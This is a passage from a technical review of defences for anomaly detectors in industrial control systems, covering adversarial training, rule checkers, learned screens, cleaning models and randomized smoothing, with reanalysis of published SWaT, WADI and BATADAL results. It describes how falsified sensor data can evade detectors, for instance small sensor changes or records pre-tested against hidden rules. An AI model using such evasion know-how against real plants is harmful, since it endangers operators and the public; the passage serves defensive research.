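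However, that experiment did not include any attempts to hide an anomaly. The detector is trained to give perturbed normal data a low anomaly score, which should reduce false alarms from faulty sensors but could also teach it to overlook some attacks. The adversary perturbs the data by pulling a stretch of readings to its average, and the result looks much like the frozen readings typical of attacks in SWaT. The risk may be limited because the adversary flattens all sensors at once, while an attacker often freezes only one, but it would still need testing before anyone used the method in a plant.

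### A cheaper loss with random noise

Searching for a worst case for every training example takes a lot of computation. Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci, in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments*, therefore also tried sensitivity-based training, which replaces the search with random noise:

$$L_{\text{sen}}=\|x-\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x))\|_2+\gamma\,\|\mathrm{Enc}(x)-\mathrm{Enc}(x+\Delta)\|_2 .$$

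Here Δ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, one per channel, and γ is a weight. The first term is the usual reconstruction error on clean data. The second again penalises changes in the code when the input changes, but the input change is now random. This needs one extra encoder pass per example instead of a search.

Training with random noise prepares a detector less well for attacks than adversarial training does, because random noise rarely points in the direction that would hurt the detector most, while an attacker looks for that direction. Salehi and colleagues saw a small difference on handwritten digits even without any attack, with an average AUC of 95.9% for random noise and 97.5% for adversarial training. Flatscher and colleagues got their best results with very little noise, a standard deviation of 0.000015.

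### The test on a water network

Flatscher and colleagues trained three copies of one autoencoder on BATADAL's normal data, one each with the ordinary loss, the adversarial loss and the sensitivity-based loss. The test data covered 2,089 hours, including 407 hours of attacks. A white-box attacker then tried to disguise each attack hour by running PGD in reverse to lower the reconstruction error below the threshold. The attacker could alter either all 51 input channels or only those with the most effect.

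Hardness of evasion here means the average L2 size of the change, divided by the number of channels available. Failed attacks are the hours that the attacker could not disguise. Higher values of both measures are better for a defender.

| Channels the attacker can alter | Hardness: ordinary | Hardness: adversarial | Hardness: sensitivity | Failed: ordinary | Failed: adversarial | Failed: sensitivity |
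|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 (100%) | 0.0123 | 0.0215 | 0.0087 | 22.7% | 18.3% | 22.0% |
| 37 (75%) | 0.0114 | 0.0082 | 0.0097 | 24.7% | 18.8% | 21.5% |
| 25 (50%) | 0.0069 | 0.0107 | 0.0104 | 26.7% | 22.5% | 25.7% |
| 13 (25%) | 0.0018 | 0.0210 | 0.0022 | 42.1% | 44.3% | 39.1% |
| 1 (2%) | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 60.9% | 58.2% | 61.3% |

Adversarial training raised the hardness of evasion by 75% when every channel was open, but lowered it by 28% when 37 channels were open. Flatscher and colleagues write that the adversarially trained model has the highest hardness "across the board", but their table shows otherwise at 75% and 2% of the channels.

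In four of the five settings, however, the attacker failed less often against the adversarially trained detector than against the ordinary one. With all channels open, the attacker could hide 81.7% of the attack hours from the adversarially trained detector, compared with 77.3% from the ordinary one.

The two measures can disagree because the average distance includes only the hours that the attacker managed to hide. Suppose there are ten attack hours. Against the ordinary detector, the attacker hides seven, each with a change of 0.2, and cannot hide the other three. Against the retrained detector, the attacker hides the same seven with changes of the same size, and an eighth with a change of 3.0. The average rises from 0.2 to 0.55, although the retrained detector misses one more hour. An operator would care more about the missed hour, so the share of failed attacks is the better guide here.

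The last row suggests that many of these attacks would have succeeded without any disguise. With one channel, the average change is practically zero, yet 39% of the attack hours passed the ordinary detector. It probably missed those hours even without a disguise. If so, the disguise with all channels raised the ordinary detector's misses from about 39% to 77%, and the adversarially trained detector's from about 42% to 82%. About 2.7 points of the 4.4-point gap between the two detectors would then exist without the disguise, and only about 1.7 would come from it.

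Adversarial training improved both measures only when the attacker controlled 13 channels. Flatscher and colleagues consider cases with few channels the most relevant, since an intruder rarely controls everything. However, the share of failed attacks rose by only 2.2 percentage points in that case, or nine hours out of 407. This gain could be due to chance, which is how they explain the small differences in F1 on clean data (0.668 for the ordinary detector, 0.678 for the adversarially trained one and 0.656 for the sensitivity-trained one).

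One likely reason for the weak effect is that the perturbations in training were tiny. Flatscher and colleagues used PGD steps of 0.0000007, so even a thousand steps would move a reading by no more than 0.0007. The perturbations in the test were much larger. Multiplying the hardness for the ordinary detector by its 51 channels gives an average change of about 0.63, more than a hundred times what a thousand training steps could produce across all channels.

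The test attacker also had an unrealistic amount of freedom. It was limited in which channels it could change, but the altered data did not have to be physically consistent. A rule checker might therefore catch some of the attacks that evaded the detectors, in which case all three would perform better alongside one than they did in this test.

### Retraining with labelled attacks

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020) used labelled recordings of attacks on a small power system testbed with four automatic breakers and 128 channels. They trained two classifiers, a Random Forest and a single decision tree called J48. Neither has a gradient to follow, so they ran JSMA on a neural network and used the resulting records against both classifiers. As a shortcut, they generated these perturbed examples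 only once. The attacker is an insider who knows the data and the channels but not the model.

They then added a sample of the falsified attack records to the training data and retrained. The F1 scores after retraining were 0.76 for the Random Forest and 0.80 for J48. A revised journal version, Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2021), gives the same two scores, but nearly everything they should be compared with is different:

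| Random Forest / J48 | 2020 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| F1 in cross-validation on the training data | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.94 / 0.87 |
| F1 on unaltered test data | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| Stated fall under attack, in points | 16 / 20 | 6 / 11 |
| Share of falsified records added in retraining | 20% | 10% |
| F1 after retraining | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.80 |
| Stated gain from retraining, in points | 2 / 11 | 11 / 17 |

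The 2020 version is also inconsistent. It gives the Random Forest's F1 under the worst attack as 0.57, which is 10 points below 0.67, not 16. The 2021 version measures the gains from retraining against the best score each classifier had reached under any attack setting, so they do not show how much retraining repaired the damage from the worst attack.

The largest drop in the table occurs before any data is falsified. In the 2021 version, the Random Forest scored 0.94 in cross-validation, where each part of the training data serves in turn as a test, and 0.61 on the test set. Both sets are random parts of the same data, so a gap of 33 points suggests that they were prepared differently. On the unaltered test set, the two classifiers caught only 54% to 56% of the attack records and raised false alarms on 38% to 42% of the benign ones. A detector this inaccurate is unusable, so its response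 to falsified data is weak evidence of how a usable one would respond.

The scores after retraining are also suspiciously high. A defence against evasion should, at best, bring a detector back to its score before the attack, but the retrained Random Forest scored 0.76 on falsified data, compared with 0.61 for the original on unaltered data. Anthi and colleagues made the extra training records from attack records in the test set. JSMA often changes a record very little (in one printed example, a reading moves from 0.7645 to 0.7650), so the classifiers were retrained on near-copies of some of their test records. This overlap may explain part of the improvement.

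The quoted scores also come from selected attack settings. The Random Forest improved at every setting, but J48 improved significantly at only about 30% of them. Anthi and colleagues did not generate new falsified records aimed at the retrained classifiers, so the result applies only to an attacker who does not react to the defence.

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues later reported a higher figure on SWaT in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025). They used JSMA to generate 112,480 records, added them to SWaT's seven days of normal data and trained three tree-based classifiers. The best, a gradient boosting classifier (a sequence of trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it), reached 95% accuracy on SWaT's attack recording, which they describe as data they had not used in training.

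That description is true only in a narrow sense, because Mustafa and colleagues made the 112,480 training records by altering the same attack recording they later used for testing. A fair test would generate the training records from some of the attacks and test on others.

The accuracy figure also doesn't show how many attacks the classifiers missed. Normal operation makes up 88% of the recording, so the Random Forest was 88% accurate even though it never raised an alarm and missed all 53,900 attack records. The gradient boosting classifier caught 34,060 of them, or 63%, with no false alarms. The paper reports its F1 as 0.97, treating normal operation as the class to be detected. With attacks as that class, as is usual in this field, its F1 is about 0.77. The third classifier, a single decision tree, caught 31,973 attack records in its best run but only 46 in the run listed as average.

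The experiment tested whether artificial attack records can help a classifier that has few real ones, and they did, with qualifications, for one of three classifiers. It did not measure evasion, because the test attacks were SWaT's ordinary, undisguised ones.

### Attacks unlike the training examples

Adversarial training prepares a detector for the changes that the engineer included in training. For example, if an L-infinity limit lets each reading change by at most 0.05, no training example shows a tank level of 0.80 reported as 0.55. Raising the limit to 0.25 would cover that change, but PGD would then also move all the other channels by up to 0.25, so the training set would contain combinations of readings that no plant could produce.

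Training on impossible data is a common problem. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed work on attacks against detectors for network traffic and found that many studies fed perturbed records to a model without checking whether such traffic could exist. In one of their examples, a perturbed record has a minimum gap between packets of 26 seconds and a maximum of 24. A model might well misjudge that record, but no attacker could send it, so training on it doesn't prepare the model for a real attack. The equivalent in a plant would be a record showing an on/off pump as 30% on.

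Recent work on plant data suggests that the standard attacks used in training are also weaker than those an informed intruder would use. In June 2026, Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues benchmarked 14 detectors for SWaT and BATADAL in *FEVA-ICS*. Their black-box attacker can alter sensor readings but not actuators, and can see whether the detector raises an alert. Their own attack, which keeps related sensors in step with one another and the data consistent over time, did better throughout than FGSM and PGD computed on a stand-in model.

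The comparison is between attacks and doesn't include adversarial training, but it is relevant to that defence because engineers train with FGSM, PGD and JSMA. A detector hardened against PGD may have learned to spot irregularities that a plant-aware attack doesn't contain. To defend against plant-aware attacks, an engineer would have to include them in step 2 of the loop, and then consider what the next attack will look like. However, Ghosh and colleagues allow their attacker trial inputs, which Erba and colleagues rule out.

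### What it costs

Adversarial training adds no delay once the detector is running, because the network has the same size and does the same arithmetic for each reading. This is also true of Hojjati and Armanfard's time-series method, which discards the second network after training and computes the anomaly score with the detector alone.

The extra computation happens during training. Each PGD step takes about as much work as one ordinary training step, so with ten PGD steps per example, training takes about eleven times as long. The added time is minor for a small autoencoder trained on a year of hourly readings, but it grows for larger networks and for plants that log every second. Each retraining also takes this extra time, and retraining may be needed often because plants change, as SWaT did within its eleven-day recording.

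Some researchers try to make the repeated training more efficient. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025), which studies false data in vehicle networks, repeatedly retrains a detector on a growing set of perturbed examples and uses a score to pick out the difficult ones. By contrast, Water Online (2025) describes RADIANT, a Texas A&M University system for power grids and water plants that works without retraining. Each retraining also gives an intruder another chance to tamper with the training data, so *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* recommends integrity controls on it.

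Training a detector to resist one kind of change can also weaken its detection of something else. Ahsan and Liu (2026), in *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, studied an attacker who alters harmless messages in an industrial network so that the detector raises false alarms. They estimated that even a small number of these alarms could delay the investigation of real ones by up to two hours in a day. After adversarial training, the detectors classified the altered messages correctly but became drastically worse at recognising several kinds of real attack. The altered messages lay close to real attacks in the models' internal representation, so moving the decision boundary to let the messages through also let through some of the attacks.

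## Can false readings be screened out or cleaned before they reach the detector?

An engineer can also leave the detector unchanged and put a layer in front of it. The layer can be a rule checker, a learned screen or a cleaning model. A learned screen is a separate model that tries to recognise falsified data, while a cleaning model replaces the input with its estimate of the genuine reading. Rule checkers have the best evidence behind them in a plant, but an attacker who can test data against the rules gets past them. Learned screens often miss falsifications unlike those in their training data, and cleaning can erase the signs of the attack.

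### What the falsified data did to a bare detector

Jia and colleagues tested rule checkers and learned screens against the same kinds of falsified data. Their forecasting detector, a recurrent network, predicted each SWaT reading from the previous 12 seconds. A white-box attacker altered the attack recordings of SWaT and WADI in a single gradient step, both to hide attacks and to cause false alarms during normal operation. In some runs the attacker altered only the sensor readings, and in others also the reported states of pumps and valves.

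| Data altered | SWaT precision | SWaT recall | SWaT accuracy | WADI precision | WADI recall | WADI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.86 | 89.40% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 71.36% |
| Sensors, 1% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 52.38% | 0.43 | 0.65 | 52.85% |
| Sensors, 10% | 0.65 | 0.58 | 48.78% | 0.42 | 0.67 | 49.88% |
| Sensors 1%, pumps and valves | 0.52 | 0.50 | 51.85% | 0.34 | 0.96 | 33.28% |
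| Sensors 10%, pumps and valves | 0.12 | 0.84 | 28.84% | 0.33 | 0.95 | 32.23% |

The largest fall in accuracy on SWaT, from 89.40% to 28.84%, came mostly from false alarms. The detector still flagged 84% of the attack moments, but the figures imply that it also flagged nearly four fifths of the normal ones. On WADI, altering pumps and valves raised recall from 0.70 to 0.96, so an attacker trying to hide would have done better not to alter the data. Some of the smallest changes hid attacks best. Altering only SWaT's sensors, by 1%, lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.53.

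The rows are not strictly comparable, because the team relabelled each altered version of the data according to whether the sensors were inside their permitted ranges. The precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 60% of moments were labelled as attacks in the unaltered SWaT data, but only about 11% in the most heavily altered version. Accuracy depends on this percentage, so recall is a safer measure of how well the alterations hide attacks.

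### Rule checkers

SWaT's rule checker has 23 rules covering 20 actuators and 11 sensors. Each rule gives a condition, the state that must follow and the time allowed. If the tank level LIT101 is at or below 250 millimetres, both pumps that draw from the tank must be off within two seconds. If the level in a later tank, LIT301, is at or below 800, at least one of those pumps must be running within twelve seconds. Falsified data showing LIT101 at 240 millimetres with a pump still running would break the first rule. A steady false reading of 700 would break neither, even if the real tank were overflowing, because neither condition would apply.

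The checker caught 88.12% of the falsified data in which the attacker had altered sensors by 10% along with pumps and valves. Of the records caught, 71.28% broke a single rule, which requires two pumps to be off once a chemical sensor drops below 240. Seven of the 23 rules never triggered. The protection against this attack therefore came from a much smaller part of the plant than one would expect from 23 rules.

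Jia and colleagues treat the neural detector's 86.11% accuracy on the data that got past the checker as a recovery from 28.84%. But its precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.93 imply that about 86% of the remaining moments belonged to one class, so a detector that always gave the same answer would have been about as accurate. The 88.12% figure is better evidence that rules help.

In the next test, an attacker who could try records against the hidden rules produced data that broke none of them and cut the detector's accuracy to 39.56%. Much of the loss again came from false alarms, as the detector still flagged 76% of the attack moments but also flagged about two thirds of the normal ones. A laptop produced four days of falsified data in four to six hours, so computation would not have stopped the attacker. Having to test records on the plant itself might have, because every failed trial there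 raises an alarm, but an attacker with a copy of the checker would avoid this.

A larger gap in the evidence is that Jia and colleagues report no rule-checker result for the 1% sensor change, which hid more of the attacks than the heavy falsification did. They observe that small changes to sensor values do not affect the decisions of the rules, which mostly concern the states of pumps and valves. The 88.12% figure therefore applies to falsified data that are easy for rules to catch. Jia and colleagues also did not investigate whether the evasions could lead to physical damage.

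The rules take very little computation because each compares only a few values, and SWaT's checker runs inside the PLCs. The delay is the time each rule allows, from two to twelve seconds in the examples. If an attacker falsifies only the data sent to the SCADA system, a checker in the PLC still receives the true readings and can detect that the process is misbehaving, while a checker next to the detector receives the false ones.

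The main drawback is the work of writing the rules. WADI had no rule checker at the time, so the team could test this defence on only one plant. *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection* (Feng, Palleti and colleagues, 2019) uses data mining to generate the rules, also called invariants. *GeCos Replacing Experts* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues) reports that GeCo, which also learns from recorded data, performs on par with rules written by experts. However, rules learned from data have the same gaps as the recording.

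Rules can also be too loose. *SAIN*, by Abbas, Ozmen and colleagues, makes the rules depend on the PLC's current state, which determines how it interprets sensor data and issues commands. A rule that has to hold in every state must allow whatever any of them permits, which leaves an attacker more room. Converting readings into categories also leaves room for false ones. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*, a May 2026 article on research at RWTH Aachen University, describes how systems that model a process turn continuous readings such as tank levels into discrete labels. If "medium" covers everything from 500 to 800 millimetres, a false reading of 700 gets the same label as a true reading of 790.

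In a power grid, the physical check on readings is the residual test, which misses false data that fit the grid's equations. According to *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026), an attacker can produce such data without knowing the equations.

*Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) proposes to look for data that fit the equations too well. Real measurements contain random error. An attacker who generates false measurements with a neural network tends to lose that error, because a network learns the part of the data that repeats. Suppose the residual has ν independent components, scaled so that each has a variance of 1 in genuine data. Its squared length then averages ν. The paper assumes that in generated data the variance is at most *c* < 1 in every direction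 and the squared length of the mean is at most *b*, so that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|d\|^2\le c\nu+b<\nu\quad\text{whenever}\quad b<(1-c)\nu .$$

With ν = 70, *c* = 0.3 and *b* = 5, the residual would average at most 26 for generated data. For genuine data it would average 70, with a standard deviation of about 12, so a lower limit on the residual would separate the two well. The guarantee depends on the network removing the noise, which the paper assumes and doesn't derive from the way such networks train. The screen also misses the older attack of adding **Hc** to genuine measurements, because that attack keeps their noise.

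### Learned screens

Jia and colleagues also trained two models to separate falsified records from genuine ones: a small neural network and a Random Forest of ten trees. Half of the data was original and half falsified, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. They held back 30% of the data for testing. They trained each model separately on each of the four kinds of falsification, then tested it on all four. The table gives some of the accuracies for SWaT, with the neural network before the slash and the forest after it.

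| Trained on | Tested on sensors, 1% | Tested on sensors, 10% | Tested on sensors 10%, pumps and valves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, 1% | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.99 |
| Sensors, 10% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.99 |
| Sensors 10%, pumps and valves | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Every screen was nearly perfect on the kind of falsification it had trained on. On kinds it had not trained on, accuracy was 0.50 in 12 of the 48 pairings of screen and falsification across both plants and both models. The F1 score in those 12 was close to zero, which means the screen labelled almost every record genuine.

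A screen trained on 10% changes can separate genuine from altered records with a loose boundary, so 1% changes can fall on the genuine side. Training on the smallest changes produces a tighter boundary, which also catches larger ones. Screens trained on data with altered pump and valve states probably relied on those states, which were easier to detect, and learned little about sensors. On WADI, the forest scored at least 0.99 in every pairing, but the neural network again scored 0.50 on sensor-only changes after training on data with altered pumps and valves.

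Training a screen on 1% changes may not be enough, because an attacker can choose smaller ones and the study included none. The near-perfect scores may also be partly due to how regular the falsified data were. A single gradient step moves sensors by a fixed proportion, and a model can learn that pattern without learning much about tampering in general. The attacker also tried to fool only the recurrent detector, not the screens.

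A screen trained only on clean data need not depend on particular attacks. *DODEM* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2023) uses such a screen with models that predict how long an industrial machine will last, and compares two screening methods on simulated aircraft-engine data from NASA. The local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a record's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, reached an average F2 score of 89%. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, reached 63%. F2 is similar to F1 but gives recall more weight. The system sends flagged records to an adversarially trained model and the rest to an ordinary one, which avoids the loss of accuracy on clean data that adversarial training tends to cause.

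Screening methods from engine maintenance transfer only partly to attack detection. In engine maintenance, unusual data can be a sign of tampering, and the predictive model does a separate job. In a plant, a screen that learns normal data and flags the rest is effectively a second attack detector. It has the same weakness to false readings that look normal, so its value depends on whether one falsification can fool both.

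The screens need little computation. The forest took five minutes to train and the neural network six. A network of three layers with 100 units each needs roughly 25,000 multiplications to check one record of 51 values, which takes an ordinary computer far less than the second between readings. False alarms could be a bigger problem, because every genuine record that a screen wrongly rejects adds to the detector's own false alarms.

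### Cleaning by projection

Cleaning starts from the idea that normal readings occupy a small part of all possible combinations of values. A model that has learned this set can project any input, meaning move it to the nearest point in the set. The distance moved is the anomaly score.

Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*, used projection to defend autoencoders on data from SWaT and WADI. An ordinary autoencoder can be unstable, so that a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. Exact projection cannot be. Let *f*(*x*) be the closest point to *x* in the learned set, err(*x*) the distance between them, and *y* a falsified version of *x* at most ε away. Then

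$$\mathrm{err}(x)=\|x-f(x)\|\le\|x-f(y)\|\le\|x-y\|+\|y-f(y)\|\le\epsilon+\mathrm{err}(y).$$

The first inequality holds because no point in the set is closer to *x* than *f*(*x*), and the second is the triangle inequality. So an attacker who changes the readings by ε can lower the score by at most ε.

In the three-channel example, the unconcealed attack produced squared errors that add up to 0.0254, a distance of about 0.16, while the alarm threshold is a distance of about 0.08. If 0.16 were the exact distance to the learned set, the attacker would have to change the readings by at least 0.08 to avoid the alarm. The attacker in the example changed one tank level by 0.25, which is more than that minimum, so the limit would only rule out much smaller changes.

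Nobody can compute the exact projection, because the learned set has a complicated shape. Goodge and colleagues approximate it with the Approximate Projection Autoencoder (APAE). After the encoder produces a code, APAE adjusts it step by step to bring the decoder's output closer to the input. It also divides each channel's error by that channel's typical error, so that a few channels the network always reproduces badly don't dominate the score. The bound on the attacker doesn't hold for the approximation. Each adjustment needs a pass through the decoder and back, so APAE takes several times as much computation per reading as a plain autoencoder.

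*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) argues that APAE was not tested thoroughly, because the attacker altered only anomalies and not normal data. This matters less for a plant, where an attacker who wants to hide would alter the anomalies. The same paper found that defences trained on altered normal data were less robust when the attacker altered anomalies, which is another reason to doubt that adversarial training on normal data alone helps against concealment. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) notes that APAE also works only for detectors built on autoencoders.

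*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (Cao, Lin and Chen, 2024) later retested APAE on photographs of manufactured products. It measured an average AUC of 0.65 on clean images and 0.30 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 2/255 of its range. APAE was probably a poor fit for these images, since it was weak even on clean ones, so the result is little evidence of how it would do on tank levels and flow rates. The idea of projection has held up better than APAE's version of it. On two collections of product images, *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that reconstruction methods closer to true projection detected defects markedly better than a standard autoencoder.

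### Cleaning with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from data. To clean an input, an engineer adds enough noise to drown out an attacker's small changes, and the model then removes the noise and fills in what the data would normally look like. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection* (2024) applies this method to computer-network traffic. It describes the method as practical because the model cleans the data before it reaches the detector, the detector needs no retraining, and the defence often does not depend on the type of attack.

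Cleaning can hide a real attack, because a model trained only on normal data moves all readings toward normal. Suppose an attack on the three-channel plant produces readings of (0.80, 0.60, 0.30), which a cleaning model changes to (0.65, 0.58, 0.35). If the detector reproduces the cleaned readings as (0.58, 0.58, 0.34), the mean squared error is about 0.0017, below the threshold of 0.002. Cleaning would then have suppressed the alarm even though the attacker concealed nothing.

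Cao and colleagues measured this effect by placing a diffusion-based cleaner in front of CFA, a leading detector of defects in product images. Without the cleaner, CFA had an AUC of 0.99 on clean images and almost 0 under attack. The columns show how many of a possible 1,000 noise steps the researchers applied before cleaning.

| Average AUC | 5 steps | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
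| Clean images | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Attacked images | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A little noise left most of the attacker's changes in place, and more noise removed the defects along with those changes. The AUC under attack did not get far above 0.5, the level of random guessing, at any setting.

Their own method, AdvRAD, uses the diffusion model as the detector. It lets the model remove the defect and the attacker's changes together, then compares the result with the original input. A large difference means an anomaly. For an input *x*, random noise ε and a setting *ā* between 0 and 1 (lower for more noise), the method computes

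$$x_k=\sqrt{\bar a}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar a}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \tilde x=\frac{x_k-\sqrt{1-\bar a}\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar a}},$$

where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the model's estimate of the noise. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $\tilde x-x=\sqrt{(1-\bar a)/\bar a}\,(\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon)$, so the difference depends only on how badly the model estimated the noise. On normal data the estimate is good. On a defect, the model mistakes part of the defect for noise and removes it.

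AdvRAD's average AUC on the same images was 0.94 without an attack and 0.81 with one. Under attack, it was 0.996 for metal grids but only 0.39 for cables. On a second set of images, an adaptive attacker who averaged over the method's random noise lowered the AUC from 0.81 to 0.74, and for images of candles from 0.63 to 0.46. The team also averaged the score over added noise to get a provable guarantee, but the AUC for bottles dropped from 0.999 to 0.665 when they raised the noise level from 0.125 to 0.25, probably because the noise covered the defects.

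Comparing the input with its cleaned version also suits sensor data. *A Variational Autoencoder Framework for Robust, Physics-Informed Cyberattack Recognition* (2023) reconstructs industrial sensor readings and looks for attacks in the difference between the original and the reconstruction. This prevents the cleaning step from hiding an attack, but the model has nothing to repair if a false reading already looks normal. An intruder in a plant may also change a few channels by a lot, whereas the attacker in the image tests could change every pixel slightly.

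Cleaning readings before they reach a detector is more promising where labelled attacks exist. A cleaning model trained on both normal and attack records can remove an attack's disguise so that it looks like an ordinary attack, which a classifier then recognises. *INTARG* (2026), a study of attacks on forecasting models, cites a diffusion-based cleaner for classifying power-system events that accounts for real-time constraints. It also notes that defences for forecasting models often trade off robustness, accuracy and computation.

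Diffusion models usually remove noise in many small steps, which makes them slow. On an Nvidia K80, an old graphics processor, AdvRAD took 46 seconds per image with 100 steps, which is too slow for a plant that logs every second. With one step, it took half a second and was at least as accurate on the three products that Cao and colleagues compared. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the run time of diffusion-based cleaning depends largely on input size. Twelve seconds of SWaT data contain 612 values, compared with nearly 200,000 in one of the colour images, so a cleaner for plant data could probably be much smaller and faster.

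## What does randomized smoothing guarantee for sensor data?

Tests of adversarial training, screening and cleaning can only show that particular attacks failed. Randomized smoothing runs a detector on many noisy copies of the same input and combines the outputs. The combined result provably stays the same for any change to the input within a certified radius, whatever method the attacker uses. This proof works for almost any detector, including large neural networks. For plant data, though, the radius is small compared with the changes an intruder would want to make, and the method is poorly suited to on/off values such as pump states.

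### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee on which most later work builds. Take a detector that labels a stretch of data *x* as "attack" or "normal". Smoothing it takes five steps:

1. Make *n* copies of *x* and add fresh random noise to every value in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
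2. Run the detector on every copy and count the labels.
3. Output the label with the most votes.
4. From the count, compute a lower limit *p* on the share of votes that this label would get from infinitely many copies. The limit holds with a chosen confidence, usually 99.9%.
5. If *p* is above one half, report the certified radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise, abstain.

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96.

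The guarantee works because a change **δ** to the readings moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by **δ**. If **δ** is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes can't change. Cohen and colleagues worked out which detector would lose the most votes: one whose boundary between "attack" and "normal" is a flat plane at right angles to **δ**. Its vote share falls from *p* to

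$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as the L2 size of **δ** is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 950 of 1,000 copies vote "attack". The lower limit on the true share is then about 0.925, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.44 = 0.72. If an attacker made a change of size 0.5, at least 67% of the votes would still be for "attack".

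The radius is also the largest that anyone can prove from the vote share alone. Cohen and colleagues showed that for every change longer than *R*, some detector with the same vote share would give a different answer. Proving a larger radius therefore requires knowing more about the detector.

With 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in 1,000 may be wrong, so a detector that decides once a second could issue up to about 86 wrong certificates a day. The detector can also abstain. Cohen and colleagues' image classifier abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000, and an attacker can force more abstentions by pushing the vote towards a tie. A plant would need a rule for handling abstentions, because raising an alarm every time would let an attacker cause false alarms, while never raising one would let an attacker use abstentions to hide.

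Noise also reduced accuracy in Cohen and colleagues' tests, even though they trained their classifiers on noisy images. A classifier with σ at 0.25 labelled 67% of images correctly and had a guarantee at radius 0.5 for 49%. One with σ at 1.00 labelled 44% correctly and had a guarantee at radius 3.0 for 12%. Anomaly detectors may tolerate less noise, because strong noise can hide the anomaly itself, as Cao and colleagues found with product defects.

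### From votes to anomaly scores

Most plant detectors compute an anomaly score. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains why smoothing this score by averaging it over the noisy copies works badly. The guarantee for an average depends on the lowest and highest scores the detector can produce, and a reconstruction error has no upper limit.

Suppose a detector's scores can range from 0 to 100, its average score over noisy copies of the input is 0.01, and the alarm threshold is 0.002. With σ = 0.5, the proof guarantees only that the average stays between 0.0012 and 0.064 after a change of size 0.25. The threshold lies inside that range, so the alarm isn't guaranteed to stay on, even though the original average is five times the threshold. If the scores have no upper limit, the proof gives no guarantee.

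Chiang and colleagues replaced the average with a percentile. Let $h_p(x)$ be the score below which a fraction *p* of the noisy copies fall, so that $h_{0.5}$ is the median. For every change **δ** with an L2 size below *r*,

$$h_{\underline p}(x)\;\le\;h_p(x+\delta)\;\le\;h_{\overline p}(x),\qquad \underline p=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),\quad \overline p=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

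The attacker can move the median no further than two other percentiles of the scores the defender has already computed. With σ at 0.5 and a change of size 0.25, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If a suspicious stretch of data has a median score of 0.0085 and a 31st percentile of 0.0060, no change of that size can bring the median below 0.0060, so the alarm stays on if its threshold is lower than that. For a change of size 1.0, the lower limit would be the 2.3rd percentile, which might well be below the threshold.

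The method can only estimate a percentile from a limited number of copies, so it picks a more cautious score from the sorted list. With 1,000 copies, it would use about the 263rd lowest score instead of the 309th to be 99.9% sure that the true 31st percentile is at least that high.

For a fixed threshold, the median version is the same as voting, because the median lies above the threshold exactly when more than half of the copies raise an alarm. Both methods then give the same radius. But the percentile version also bounds the score itself, so an engineer can change the threshold without starting again, and it allows percentiles other than the median.

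### How passes buy radius

Every noisy copy requires one run, or pass, of the detector, and the number of passes limits what anyone can prove. Even if all *n* copies agree, the true share of votes could be slightly below 100%. With a permitted error α (0.001 for 99.9% confidence), the lower limit on that share is α^(1/*n*), so the largest provable radius is

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

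For noise of 0.5 and the median score, this gives:

| Passes per decision | Largest provable radius |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 0 |
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

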